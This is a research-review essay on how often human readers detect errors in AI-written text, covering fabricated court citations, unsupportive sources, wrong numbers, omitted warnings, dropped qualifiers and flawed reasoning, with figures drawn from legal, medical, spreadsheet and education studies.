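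People caught citing invented sources do not always check their sources the next time. Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a US campaign group, filed a corrected brief after citing fake cases, and Techdirt reported in June 2026 that the correction contained more fake cases.

None of this gives a miss rate. In every confirmed case in Charlotin's database, the person who filed the document missed the invention or never checked, and somebody else caught it, so an invention that nobody caught would not appear. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database generally covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and that fake citations as a whole are more numerous. Matthew Lee, a barrister who keeps a similar list for the UK, had counted 100 confirmed and suspected cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination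 Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Закон і Бізнес reports that he thinks there may be many more, because lower courts leave many decisions unpublished.

The same problem makes the recent fall in cases hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by late November. He mainly credits better AI models and does not think hallucinations are a major problem in the courts. He may well be right, but the count would also fall if the remaining fabrications were harder to catch or if judges had stopped mentioning them.

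Invented sources are unusually likely to be caught in court, because each side has a motive to look up what the other cites. Someone reading an AI answer at home has no opponent to check its sources for them.

Published research partly avoids the selection problem, because anyone can check the reference lists later. *GhostCite* (2026) checked 2.2 million citations in 56,000 papers. About 1% of the papers contained an invalid citation, and the rate rose by 81% in 2025. All of these citations got past the authors and, where the papers were peer reviewed, the reviewers. The true number of invented citations could be higher, because the search flagged only titles that matched no known work and could miss an invention that closely resembled a real paper. It could also be lower, because some of the flagged works may be real but poorly indexed.

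People made mistakes in references long before chatbots existed, so *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures how many references matched no known work before language models came into use, and treats only the later increase as a sign of AI invention. This method can estimate how many invented references reached print, but not what share of them readers caught, because nobody counts the ones that authors and reviewers removed before publication.

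### Real sources that do not support the claim

A citation can also be wrong when the source is real. In January 2026 the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees in Delaware, told the court that the other side's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with an AI tool without verifying the citations, and filed a correction. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of what the cases said, so the defendants had to write to the court again.

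The correction made the error harder to find. A search for the exact words will expose a fake quotation, but someone has to read the case to discover that it does not support a paraphrase. The reference may be accurate in every detail and still not support the sentence that cites it.

Long AI-written research reports often cite real, relevant pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions and scored each citation on whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims. The contrast is clearest for GPT-5.4. All of its links worked and 94% of the pages were relevant, but fewer than half of the claims had support.

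These figures may overstate the problem. The team applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. A claim also failed if the AI judge was uncertain. The team calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

Biomedical answers show a similar pattern, with lower rates of outright failure. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), two AI judges compared claims with the papers cited for them. One judge found that 16% of the papers did not support the claim at all, and the other found 11%. Partial support was much more common. Of 3,342 real citations by the model DeepSeek-V4, one judge rated 41% as supporting the claim, 46% as partly supporting it and 13% as not supporting it. The judges read only titles and abstracts, so some of the missing support may be in the full papers. The audit also found no sign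 that answers with unsupportive citations were worse grounded in other respects, so readers probably cannot judge the citations by the quality of the rest of the answer.

None of these audits tested human readers, so there is no detection rate for this kind of error. The checking rates suggest that it would be low. If readers checked one citation in ten at random and recognized every unsupportive source they opened, they would still miss 90% of the unsupportive sources. Real checking is not random, and Ding and colleagues found that people who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. If that distrust falls on the right answers, readers will catch somewhat more than 10%. But many of those checks may have gone no further than the web address, which doesn't show whether a real, relevant source supports the claim.

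## How often do wrong numbers and small factual changes get past readers?

A reader can expose an invented source by searching for it, but a small factual error gives no reason to search. Suppose a chatbot writes, "The Suez Canal opened in 1867 and links the Mediterranean to the Red Sea." The canal opened in 1869, but the rest of the sentence is true and 1867 is a believable date. To notice the error, a reader must know the exact year or look it up. Even readers who know the year may miss the error, since people who know that Noah built the ark often don't notice when "Moses" replaces his name, an effect called the Moses illusion.

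In experiments on small factual changes, miss rates ranged from about a fifth for doctors looking for errors to three-quarters for ordinary readers of chatbot answers.

### Slight and gross errors in chatbot answers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) compared small errors with large ones. They took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection that tests whether AI models repeat common misconceptions, and had ChatGPT write a correct answer, a slightly false answer and a grossly false answer to each. In one example, the correct answer gave a color as white, the slightly false one changed it to a "pale violet hue", and the grossly false one made it neon green and called this a secret that space agencies were guarding.

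Each of 419 US adults read 18 answers, six of each kind. They could like, dislike or share an answer before rating its accuracy from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). For about half of them, every answer had a warning beside it that it "may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". In the table, "marked inaccurate" means a rating of 1 or 2, and the last three columns combine the warned and unwarned groups.

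| Answer | Rating without / with warning | Marked inaccurate without / with warning | Liked | Disliked | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.98 / 4.00 | not reported | 71% | 10% | 15% |
| Slightly false | 3.29 / 3.13 | 25% / 32% | 52% | 28% | 12% |
| Grossly false | 2.56 / 2.30 | 48% / 57% | 34% | 48% | 11% |

When readers got no warning, they failed to mark three-quarters of the slightly false answers and about half of the grossly false ones as inaccurate. These misses include ratings of 3, "unsure". The paper gives no false-alarm rate, but readers rated 72% of correct answers 4 or 5, so they marked at most 28% as inaccurate.

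Nahar and colleagues note that two of the five ratings count as inaccurate, so someone clicking at random would mark 40% of answers that way. Unwarned readers marked only 25%, because they tended to believe what they read. They weren't worse than random at telling true from false, since they rated correct answers clearly higher than slightly false ones.

The warning seems to have improved readers' judgment slightly without making them suspicious of everything, since it lowered the ratings of both kinds of false answer and left the ratings of correct answers unchanged. Warned readers still failed to mark 68% of the slightly false answers. They disliked more of the false answers than unwarned readers did, but the warning had no significant effect on liking or sharing. Across both groups, readers liked more than half of the slightly false answers.

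Error size may not explain the whole gap between slight and gross errors. The grossly false answers were also more sensational, and talk of closely guarded secrets could make readers suspicious whether or not the claims were true. The slightly false answers were also not all pure factual slips, because ChatGPT made them by adding small fabrications to the correct answers.

This is also an early result, since the answers came from the September 2023 version of GPT-3.5. The team had to present the task as a game to get the model to write falsehoods. Nahar and colleagues expected newer models to make little difference, but they based this on comparing different sizes of GPT-2, an even older model.

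*How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), a neuroimaging experiment with 27 participants, compared three kinds of false detail. Participants recognized 91% of wrong relations between things, 89% of wrong entities (such as people or places) and 86% of wrong attributes. These differences were not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference. The rates are far higher than those Nahar and colleagues found, but the two results need not conflict, because recognition depends heavily on how well people know the facts and how blatant the changes are.

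### Doctors reading notes with one wrong fact

Doctors reading clinical notes know far more about the subject than the public knows about TruthfulQA questions. *MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,848 clinical texts, each either correct or containing exactly one error: a wrong diagnosis, treatment, drug, next step or disease-causing organism. Most of the texts are case descriptions from medical exams, and annotators created the errors by writing in one of the wrong multiple-choice answers. The other 488 are real notes from three hospital systems. In half of these, medical students replaced a medical term with a similar but incorrect one.

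Two doctors then checked 569 of the 925 notes in the test set for errors. When they thought a note contained one, they identified the sentence and corrected it. The table shows how often each doctor was right.

| Notes | Doctor 1: error present? | Doctor 1: which sentence? | Doctor 2: error present? | Doctor 2: which sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 66% | 72% | 67% |
| From exams | 81% | 77% | 69% | 65% |
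| From hospitals | 76% | 42% | 77% | 71% |

These figures count sound notes the doctors correctly passed as well as flawed notes they caught. Ben Abacha and colleagues do not report the doctors' false alarms separately, but they do give detection rates for each kind of error. The doctors caught between 69% and 83% of errors in diagnoses, next steps, treatments and drugs, so they missed between 17% and 31%. For organisms, the detection rates were 73% and 43%, but the test set has only 18 such errors.

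The physicians editing AI-drafted messages missed about two-thirds of the errors in them. This was probably in large part because they were busy answering patients, though the errors were different too.

In one of the MEDEC exam cases, a woman has heartburn, weakness and a low blood count. The flawed note lists a stool test for hidden blood instead of the answer key's referral for endoscopy. Doctor 2 passed the note as correct. Doctor 1 flagged it because the patient had not had follow-up after a cervical biopsy, which still counts as a correct flag even though the reason was different.

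Doctor 1 may have noticed more of the errors in hospital notes than the low score for finding the sentence suggests. The students had to choose errors that contradicted at least two other parts of the note, and a reader who notices a contradiction can easily blame the wrong sentence. This rule also makes the hospital errors easier to catch than an isolated error, which contradicts nothing else on the page.

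The study included only two doctors, so it can't establish a typical rate. One did 12 points better than the other on the exam notes, but they did almost equally well on the hospital notes.

### Which wrong numbers stand out

Numbers differ from other facts because readers can sometimes reject a wrong one without knowing the right one. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*, give the example of a world record for the heaviest person written as "635 g" instead of "635 kg".

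The team, from the Japanese newspaper publisher Nikkei, sorted the errors in 234 corrections that the company's newspaper printed between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 79 concerned numbers: 29 wrong values with the right number of digits, 24 wrong dates, 15 values with the wrong number of digits, and 11 wrong units or periods. The table shows what a reader needs in order to notice different kinds of wrong number. Its examples of a total and a percentage base are invented, and the rest come from the paper.

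| Wrong number | Example | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible size | A person weighing 635 g | Common sense |
| Total that doesn't add up | Shares of 40%, 35% and 35% | Addition |
| Missing zeros | "Two tons" for 20,000 tons | A rough idea of the right size |
| Believable unit | "Per barrel" for "per gallon" | Some knowledge of the subject |
| Same number of digits | 30 million yen for 35 million | The exact figure |
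| Wrong year | June 2020 for June 2021 | The exact date |
| Wrong percentage base | "60% of patients" for "60% of patients who finished the trial" | The original data |

Missing zeros and wrong units are easy to catch only when the result is absurd. Two tons is a plausible weight for many things, and the paper had to print the correction because the error had reached its readers.

AI models seem to produce mostly the less obvious kinds of error. Iwamoto and colleagues also examined two collections of false AI answers. One included 375 wrong answers to questions about numbers, most with the same number of digits as the right answer. Across both collections, only one error involved a wrong number of digits, a wrong unit or a mix-up of Japanese characters. The numerical errors came from an older collection that researchers had produced deliberately, so current chatbots may behave differently.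 But if the pattern holds, most wrong numbers in AI answers will look about the right size.

Iwamoto and colleagues tested how well AI models, not people, catch the different kinds of error. The models caught wrong units and wrong numbers of digits relatively well, which fits the idea that errors are easier to notice when they make a quantity absurdly large or small. This is only indirect evidence about human readers.

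Appelman's *Numbers in News Articles*, an experiment with 300 people, found that some readers struggled to recall or recognize the numbers and math errors in a news article they had just read. Others reported errors that were not there. Readers who thought they had seen an error, rightly or wrongly, rated the article and its source lower.

A reader who can't remember a figure from one paragraph to the next is unlikely to notice when a later figure conflicts with it. Wrong totals also go unnoticed, because few people add up figures as they read. Journalists and editors let such errors through too. In *Maths in the news*, Pereira, Machiavelo and Azevedo examined five Portuguese newspapers over three months and found mathematical errors in more than 30% of the articles that contained mathematical information.

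Readers are better at spotting wrong numbers when they have something to compare them with. In *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News*, Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman (2016) added short sentences to news items, restating a measurement as a ratio, a rank or a different unit. In experiments with more than 3,200 people, these sentences made readers substantially better at detecting altered measurements. Such comparisons help with numbers that are far off, but they probably help less with a small change, such as 35 million yen to 30 million, because the same comparison would make either figure easier to picture.

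### Evidence from proofreading and spreadsheets

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews nine experiments in which more than 1,000 people in total searched spreadsheets for errors and, on average, caught 60% of them. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students looking for eight planted errors caught 63% when working alone, even with measures to stop them from rushing.

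Some errors are much harder to catch than others, which the averages don't show. Panko describes an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors of varying complexity. Fewer than 60% of them caught even the simplest ones, fewer than 40% caught half of the 14, fewer than 10% caught the three hardest, and nobody found all 14.

According to the same review, proofreaders do somewhat better with spelling, catching 81% of simple errors and 66% of more complex ones. People would probably catch fewer wrong digits than misspellings, because a mistyped digit usually produces another valid number with nothing visibly wrong, but these figures do not measure that directly.

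In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) planted 42 errors of four kinds in a spreadsheet and asked 13 professionals and 34 students to correct any they found. They compared the results with an earlier experiment by Howe and Simkin, who gave 228 students a nearly identical spreadsheet.

| Kind of error | Professionals corrected | Students corrected | Howe and Simkin's students detected |
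|---|---|---|---|
| Clerical (such as misspelled labels) | 17% | 11% | 66% |
| Data entry (such as negative values) | 68% | 63% | 72% |
| Broken company rules | 85% | 65% | 60% |
| Formulas | 79% | 63% | 54% |

People may catch more clerical errors when they are told to expect them. Howe and Simkin told their students that there might be spelling and other clerical errors, and the students found two-thirds of them. Bishop and McDaid did not mention clerical errors, and hardly anyone corrected them. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) notes that this category also includes incorrect dates, and suggests that the missing instruction may explain the difference.

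But some people who left these errors alone may have noticed them. Bishop and McDaid report that most of the professionals thought clerical errors were irrelevant. That makes sense for a misspelled label, but it could also lead people to neglect a wrong date that matters. Neither set of figures includes a false-alarm rate.

One of the planted errors was a missing zero. A formula that was supposed to warn when spending exceeded 70,000 used a limit of 7,000. The instructions on the spreadsheet gave the correct limit, but only 38% of the professionals and 58% of the students fixed the formula. There were only 13 professionals, so the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

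Software that recorded each person's movements showed that nearly all the professionals looked at this formula exactly twice. Those who fixed it spent an average of 14 seconds on the first visit, only slightly longer than those who didn't. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals easily understood the formula's logic and so didn't look closely at the number in it. A limit of 7,000 is also believable, so even a tenfold error wasn't obvious.

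### Wrong numbers in AI answers

No published experiment appears to have measured how often readers catch planted wrong numbers in ordinary AI prose, separately from other errors. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In that study, 90 people whose work involved data analysis saw ten statements about visitors to an online shop, four of them false. Two of the false statements misreported a correct result. For example, one said the United States had "over 2,000 times" as many visits as Colombia, when the correct figure was 1,844 times. The other two applied a percentage to the wrong group. For example, one said 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70 came from email, when that was the figure for all traffic.

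A third of the participants saw only the statements, with no data to check them against, and they showed no sign of spotting the errors. On a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate), they rated the false statements 1.63 on average and the true ones 1.11. This doesn't show that false numbers are more convincing, because the two averages come from different statements, and some of the true ones may have sounded less likely.

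Another third also saw the computer code behind the statements. They rated the true statements 2.40 and the false ones 0.03, which is almost at the midpoint of the scale, so the code helped but left many people unsure or mistaken. One of them thought the statements "mostly matched the code outputs". The remaining participants saw the steps of each calculation, with errors highlighted in red, and rated the false statements −2.17. That rating shows that people believe a clear error flag, but it doesn't show that they can find errors themselves. Law and colleagues report average ratings instead of detection rates, so these results can't be compared directly with the spreadsheet figures.

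People can miss wrong numbers even when they check the original data. *PaperAnchor* (2026) audited 300 of the numbers that AI writing agents had added or changed in 40 drafts. Two audits agreed that 13 of them, about 4%, were wrong, and counting disputed numbers could raise the share to 7%. A human checker then recomputed 122 of the numbers from the raw files, including all 13 errors, and judged six of those 13 correct. For three of those six, the checker had accepted written notes in a results file as evidence.

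## Why is missing information hard to notice?

Missing information is hard to notice because nothing in the text prompts a reader to check for it. A reader who sees a wrong dose can look up the number, but to notice that an answer about ibuprofen omits the warning about stomach ulcers, they have to think of ulcers on their own, make sure the answer doesn't mention them in other words, and then decide that it should have.

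Checking for missing information can also go wrong. *Metacognitive asymmetries in visual perception* points out that the senses register what is present, whereas people have to infer that something is absent from the belief that they would have detected it if it were there. Someone who has skimmed a long answer and remembers no warning can't reliably infer that there was none, because they may have skipped it.

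### Learning from what isn't there

Pigeons learn faster when a symbol's presence signals food than when its absence does. People show this *feature-positive effect* too. *Individual Differences in the Susceptibility to the Feature-Positive Effect* (Rassin, 2023) describes a 1980 experiment in which Newman and colleagues showed people cards with four symbols. People guessed whether each card was "good", learned whether they were right, and tried to work out the rule. They needed an average of 17.8 cards to work it out when the good cards had a triangle, compared with 62.9 when the good cards were those without one.

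The effect was much smaller in Rassin's own test. He gave 82 students ten puzzles, each with ten groups of symbols, some of which included a cat. In five puzzles, a certain symbol appeared in every group with a cat, and in the other five, it was missing from every group with a cat. On average, the students solved 2.93 of the first five and 2.52 of the others. Only 40% did better on the first five, and 20% did better on the others. Rassin's students could compare all ten groups on a single page, while Newman's had to remember earlier cards. This may explain part of the difference, though Rassin did not test this.

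People also notice an absence more easily when they expect one. In *Reducing the feature positive effect by alerting people to its existence*, Rassin (2014) found that the effect shrank when he told people that the solution might lie in something missing.

Symbol puzzles are very different from reading. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Eerland, Post and colleagues (2012) had people read a case file and decide whether a suspect was guilty. People were more likely to remember and use forensic evidence that investigators had found than the absence of such evidence.

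### Why a shortened text still looks right

*Recognition of added and deleted details in scripts* (Maki, 1989) compared additions with deletions. Thirty-two students read six accounts of everyday activities, such as making a meal, and later saw each sentence again, either unchanged or altered. Some changes added a detail, turning "She poured the beverages" into "She poured the milk", and others removed one. Before the test, Maki told the students to expect both kinds of change. Half the students took the test after ten minutes and half after a week. In the table, a false alarm is an unchanged sentence that a student called changed.

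| Test | Change | Missed | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ten minutes | Detail added | 15% | 26% | 2.3 |
| After ten minutes | Detail deleted | 39% | 26% | 1.3 |
| After a week | Detail added | 28% | 26% | 1.6 |
| After a week | Detail deleted | 66% | 39% | −0.1 |

After ten minutes, students missed more than twice as many deletions as additions. After a week, they could not tell shortened sentences from unchanged ones. Students readily noticed when an unexpected detail, such as champagne, had been added, but they missed the removal of unexpected details about as often as the removal of ordinary ones, such as milk.

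A shortened sentence contains nothing to remind readers of the missing detail, but this explains at most part of why they overlook it. Maki showed another 32 students both versions side by side, so the reminder was present, and asked them to choose the one they had read. If missing reminders were the whole problem, the difference should have disappeared. It shrank from 1.40 to 1.03 in d′, but students were still worse at recognizing sentences that had originally contained a detail.

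Maki suggests that students may have been judging whether each sentence was true. Someone who decided to eat at 6 p.m. certainly decided what time to eat, so the shorter sentence is true whenever the longer one is. (She notes that familiarity would explain the results about as well, since anyone who has read the detailed sentence has also met the general idea.)

If the truth explanation is right, it applies fairly strongly to AI answers. Without the ulcer warning, every sentence in the ibuprofen answer is still true. A careful reader could check and confirm each one and come away more confident than before. Maki's students had an advantage over this reader because they had read the complete version once.

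### How the answer sets the checklist

To check for gaps, a reader needs some idea of what a complete answer would contain. Research on shoppers suggests that people base much of that idea on the text they are reading. Failing to allow for missing information is called *omission neglect*.

Sanbonmatsu, Kardes and colleagues (2003), in *Overestimating the Importance of the Given Information in Multiattribute Consumer Judgment*, gave 171 students a short description of a bicycle that covered four of the eight features under study. Some students read about its cornering, comfort, frame and styling, and others about its components, warranty, weight and ride. After 90 seconds the researchers took the description away and asked which features matter most when judging any bicycle. On average, students listed 2.25 of the four features they had read about and 1.23 of the four they had not. Each group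 read about the features missing from the other group's description, so the features themselves can't explain the difference.

The effect was smaller among students who knew more about bicycles. Those who knew little listed, on average, 2.31 of the features they had read about and 1.00 of the others. The 18 who knew most listed 2.22 and 1.78, a difference that could be due to chance. Eighteen people are too few to show that experts are immune, but a smaller effect makes sense because experts already know which features to look for.

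The students may simply have listed what was fresh in their minds, but that would make omissions just as hard to notice. If an answer about ibuprofen covers tablet strength, time between doses and the daily maximum, a reader may assume that dosing is what matters about ibuprofen and so think the answer is complete.

Incomplete descriptions can also be as persuasive as full ones. In an earlier study that Sanbonmatsu and colleagues describe, people with low or moderate knowledge of cameras judged a camera about as favorably and confidently from a few good points as from many, even though they considered the missing information important.

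People notice missing information more often when something directs them to it. One such cue, described in *The influence of positive affect on sensitivity to important omissions*, is to have people rate every feature of a product, including those the description left out, before they say whether they would buy it. *Effects of Construal Level on Omission Detection and Multiattribute Evaluation* reports that people also notice more omissions unprompted when a judgment is near than when it is distant. Someone about to take a tablet may therefore be more alert to a missing warning than someone reading about painkillers out of interest, although this research concerned consumer choices, not medical advice.

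### Readers who had the source

If readers miss omissions because they lack a checklist, they should catch more of them when they have one. Two studies described earlier come close to testing this, but neither compared the same readers with and without a source.

In the trial by Bedi and colleagues, the three clinicians could go through the record or transcript line by line and check whether the summary included each important point. They still found only about half of the omissions (50.4%, 95% interval 41% to 60%).

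Even this figure somewhat overstates the clinicians' skill at finding omissions. They made about 33 highlights per review, in sources of only about 90 sentences, judging by the average document lengths in the two collections. Highlighting 33 of 90 sentences at random would catch more than a third of the omissions. The comparison is rough because the documents varied greatly in length, but it suggests that the clinicians did modestly better than chance.

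The 12 radiologists who proofread emergency reports for Shen and colleagues did better. The reports contained 12 planted omissions among other errors, and each radiologist found between five and 11 of the omissions (42% to 92%). Together they found 61.8% of omissions and 62.5% of wrongly inserted words. They reported errors that weren't there in only 2% to 8% of the reports. The paper's abstract says one resident found 25% of the omissions, but this seems to be a mistake. The detailed counts show that the resident found five of the 12, and only that number adds up to the resident's total.

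Experience helped radiologists find omissions, but no more than it helped them find inserted words. The eight senior and attending radiologists found 71% of the omissions and 73% of the inserted words, while the four residents found 44% and 41%.

Both tasks were easier than finding omissions in an ordinary AI answer, because the readers knew that something might be missing and had the missing material somewhere in front of them. The radiologists' task was probably the easier of the two, because an omission often showed up as a mismatch between two short sections of the same report. A person asking a chatbot about a drug has no transcript or findings section to compare the answer with. They can only check it against what they already know, which may be incomplete, so they will probably find fewer omissions than either group did.

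Doctors do notice missing information in practice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' charts. Most of the comments were positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. This doesn't show that omissions are easier to spot, because nobody counted how many of each error the summaries contained. Omissions may simply be more common, in which case doctors could miss most of them and still report more of them than of any other error. In three audits of AI-written clinical notes cited by Fox and colleagues, omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors.

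### Dropped qualifiers

An omission can be as small as a few words within a sentence, such as those that limit a claim to certain people or a certain dose, or that show how sure the speaker is. Without those words, the sentence claims more than the original and may be false, unlike Maki's shortened sentences, which claimed less and so stayed true.

People, like AI models, sometimes drop qualifiers. Fox and colleagues found an example when they compared clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations. A doctor had told a patient, "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise), but the note recorded a definite diagnosis. A colleague who later reads the note has less reason to consider a fracture than one who heard the original remark.

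The emc statement about low-dose ibuprofen shows how much can depend on a few words. Here it is in substance, first with the qualifier and then without:

> Studies do not link low-dose ibuprofen (up to 1,200 mg a day) with heart attacks.

> Studies do not link ibuprofen with heart attacks.

Suppose a man with a bad back takes 1,200 mg a day, finds it isn't enough, and is thinking of doubling the dose. He is worried about his heart, so he asks a chatbot. If he reads the first sentence, he will see that the reassurance stops at the dose he already takes, which gives him a reason to speak to a pharmacist before taking more. If he reads the second, which seems to cover any dose, he goes up to 2,400 mg a day, where the risk of a heart attack may rise slightly, according to emc.

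The second sentence counts as a commission error, but the man will find it as hard to notice as an omission. The sentence is grammatical and looks complete, so he will see the problem only if he thinks to ask "at what dose?" Looking it up may not help much, because he would probably find pages stating that low doses are not linked with heart attacks, and a hurried reader could take that as confirmation.

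Leaving out qualifiers such as "perhaps" or "in some patients" may also make readers scrutinize the whole answer less, since readers in the moral-reasoning experiment by Park and colleagues flagged fewer errors when the wording was confident. But none of the experiments described so far separately measured how often readers notice a missing qualifier.

### When is a missing fact an error?

Every answer leaves out most true facts, and an omission is an error only if somebody needs the missing fact. The ibuprofen answer leaves out the drug's melting point and the year of its discovery, but its readers don't need either. A reader may therefore notice a planted gap and not mind it, as with the skipped premises in the moral scenarios.

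Even experts disagree about which missing facts matter. Bedi and colleagues had two clinicians independently mark the important omissions in the same AI summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the clinicians scored 0.85 for hospital records and 0.72 for consultations. The team then tested an automatic tool for flagging omissions on 15 consultations. It missed 6.7% of the omissions that one clinician had marked and 21% of those that the other had marked.

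A written standard makes people and models more consistent. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade how much various details mattered, their agreement was 0.177 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.662 when a different pair of models used a written rubric to grade different details. An independent clinician later applied the rubric to 12 findings and gave nine of them the same grade, with the other three one grade apart. But graders can agree with each other while using a rubric that does not match what a given reader needs. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that a concise note can rightly leave out facts that their answer key counts as missing.

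A detection rate depends partly on which omissions the answer key includes. Suppose a summary omits ten serious facts and a doctor notices seven, a rate of 70%. If the researchers add ten minor omissions to the key and the doctor flags one of them, the rate falls to 40%. The doctor has read the summary the same way, and may have been right to ignore the other nine.

False alarms about missing information are also hard to judge. Flagging a correct date as wrong is a mistake, but a reader who flags a missing fact that isn't on the answer key may have a better idea of what matters than the person who wrote the key. Shen and colleagues had this problem when they ran an AI model on 800 real radiology reports. Ninety of the reports it flagged were false alarms, but the team judged 17 of those potentially useful. Seven of the 17 pointed out relevant details that appeared in the findings but not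 in the conclusion.

When researchers delete a fact from a text to test whether readers notice, it is also hard to be sure that the fact is gone. Fox and colleagues found that 32% of the facts they traced in clinical notes appeared in more than one place. When they tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. In most of the failures, the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. In an experiment without such checks, some of the readers who "missed" an omission may have been right that nothing was missing.

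All this makes any single detection rate for omissions hard to interpret. It probably explains some of the misses in the studies above, but it can't explain all of them. Maki asked students only whether a sentence had changed, so it didn't matter whether anyone needed the deleted detail, and they still missed far more deletions than additions. The details in her sentences were trivial, but those missing from the AI-drafted replies in the study by Biro and colleagues were important. One reply didn't tell a patient with signs of a blood clot to get help urgently. No doctor would call that advice optional, yet most of the physicians failed to correct the reply.

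## Why does wrong reasoning pass as right?

Checking the facts in an argument won't expose a bad inference, such as the one behind the advice to double every dose of ibuprofen. The reader also has to check whether each step follows from the ones before it.

The side-by-side experiments hardly tested errors of this kind, so the best evidence comes from people checking school mathematics, logic problems and computer code.

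### What checking an argument takes

Suppose a bathroom floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long, and each tile is 6 inches square. What is the floor's area in square feet? The problem comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), but this solution is invented:

> 1. The floor has 10 × 20 = 200 tiles.
> 2. Each tile is 6 inches wide, which is half a foot.
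> 3. So two tiles make a foot.
> 4. 200 ÷ 2 = 100, so the floor covers 100 square feet.

The right answer is 50. The arithmetic is correct, 6 inches is half a foot, and two tiles laid end to end make a foot. The mistake is in step 4, which uses a fact about length as if it were about area. A square foot takes four of these tiles, in two rows of two. Many readers would probably accept the solution, because 100 square feet is a believable size for a bathroom and "two tiles make a foot" sounds like the fact that step 4 needs.

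To catch the mistake, a reader has to remember at step 4 that "a foot" in step 3 was a length, notice that the question asks for an area, and see that the length doesn't give the area. Someone who only checks whether each statement is true will find nothing wrong until the final answer. It would be easier to work the problem out afresh, since multiplying 5 feet by 10 feet gives 50 square feet, but people often ask a chatbot because they can't do the work themselves or don't want to.

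*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), a study of how AI models find their own mistakes, tells the models to treat a step as wrong if they cannot justify it from the problem and the steps they have already verified. According to the instructions, a flaw "can look fine for several follow-on steps" before it leads to a visibly wrong answer. If the tile solution went on to calculate the cost of heating the floor, every later step could use the figure of 100 correctly, and a reader who started at those steps would find no error in them.

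Checking whether each step follows from the last is tiring, so readers are tempted to judge reasoning by how it sounds. This works to some extent with human authors, because people who don't understand a subject often explain it badly. It works much less well with a chatbot, which can write a well-formed sentence starting with "so" whether or not it follows from the previous one.

*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), an evaluation of AI feedback on statistics exams, also distinguishes obvious errors from ones that are hard to identify. Some of the feedback rejected "0.30 euros" because the expected answer was 30 cents, a mistake that most students should notice quickly. Other feedback gave wrong explanations in convincing language. In eight cases it confused an ordinal variable, whose categories have an order (such as small, medium and large), with one whose categories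 have no order. The paper describes these errors as hard to identify, but it did not test what students noticed.

### Students checking school mathematics

Zhou and colleagues tested readers by giving 125 undergraduates at two US universities solutions to word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Each solution had four to seven steps. The flawed solutions came from an existing collection with nine kinds of planted error: wrong calculations, miscounts, values misread from the question, contradictory steps, missing steps, invented information, wrong unit conversions, wrong operations (such as adding instead of multiplying) and wrong formulas.

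Each student read ten solutions, of which one was correct and nine each had a different kind of error. They marked each solution as correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, named the faulty step. The team randomly assigned each student to one of four displays. One was plain text. The other three were interactive and showed the same reasoning as highlighted text, as lines resembling computer code, or as a graph with arrows linking the quantities.

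| Display | Judgments that were correct | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Highlighted text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Each interactive display did significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The three did not differ significantly from one another in overall accuracy, and none of the differences in time between pairs of displays was significant. (The paper prints the same overall test result for accuracy, step-finding and time, which is probably a copying mistake, but the comparisons with plain text have their own results.)

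Zhou and colleagues also compared the displays separately for each kind of error. The interactive displays tended to do better for most kinds, but no single difference was statistically significant. Only about 30 students used each display, and each student saw one example of each kind of error, so a difference would have had to be large to reach significance.

The share of correct judgments includes judgments of the one correct solution, so it differs from the share of flawed solutions that students caught. A student who marked all ten solutions as incorrect would have scored 90%, more than the average for any display. Students reading plain text missed between 18% of the flawed solutions, if none of them recognized the correct one, and 29%, if all of them did. For the graph, the same calculation gives between 5% and 16%.

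Students may have located fewer errors than the table suggests, because they had to name the wrong step only if they marked a solution as incorrect. If the 66.1% covers only the flawed solutions they marked, readers of plain text both noticed and located only about half of the errors.

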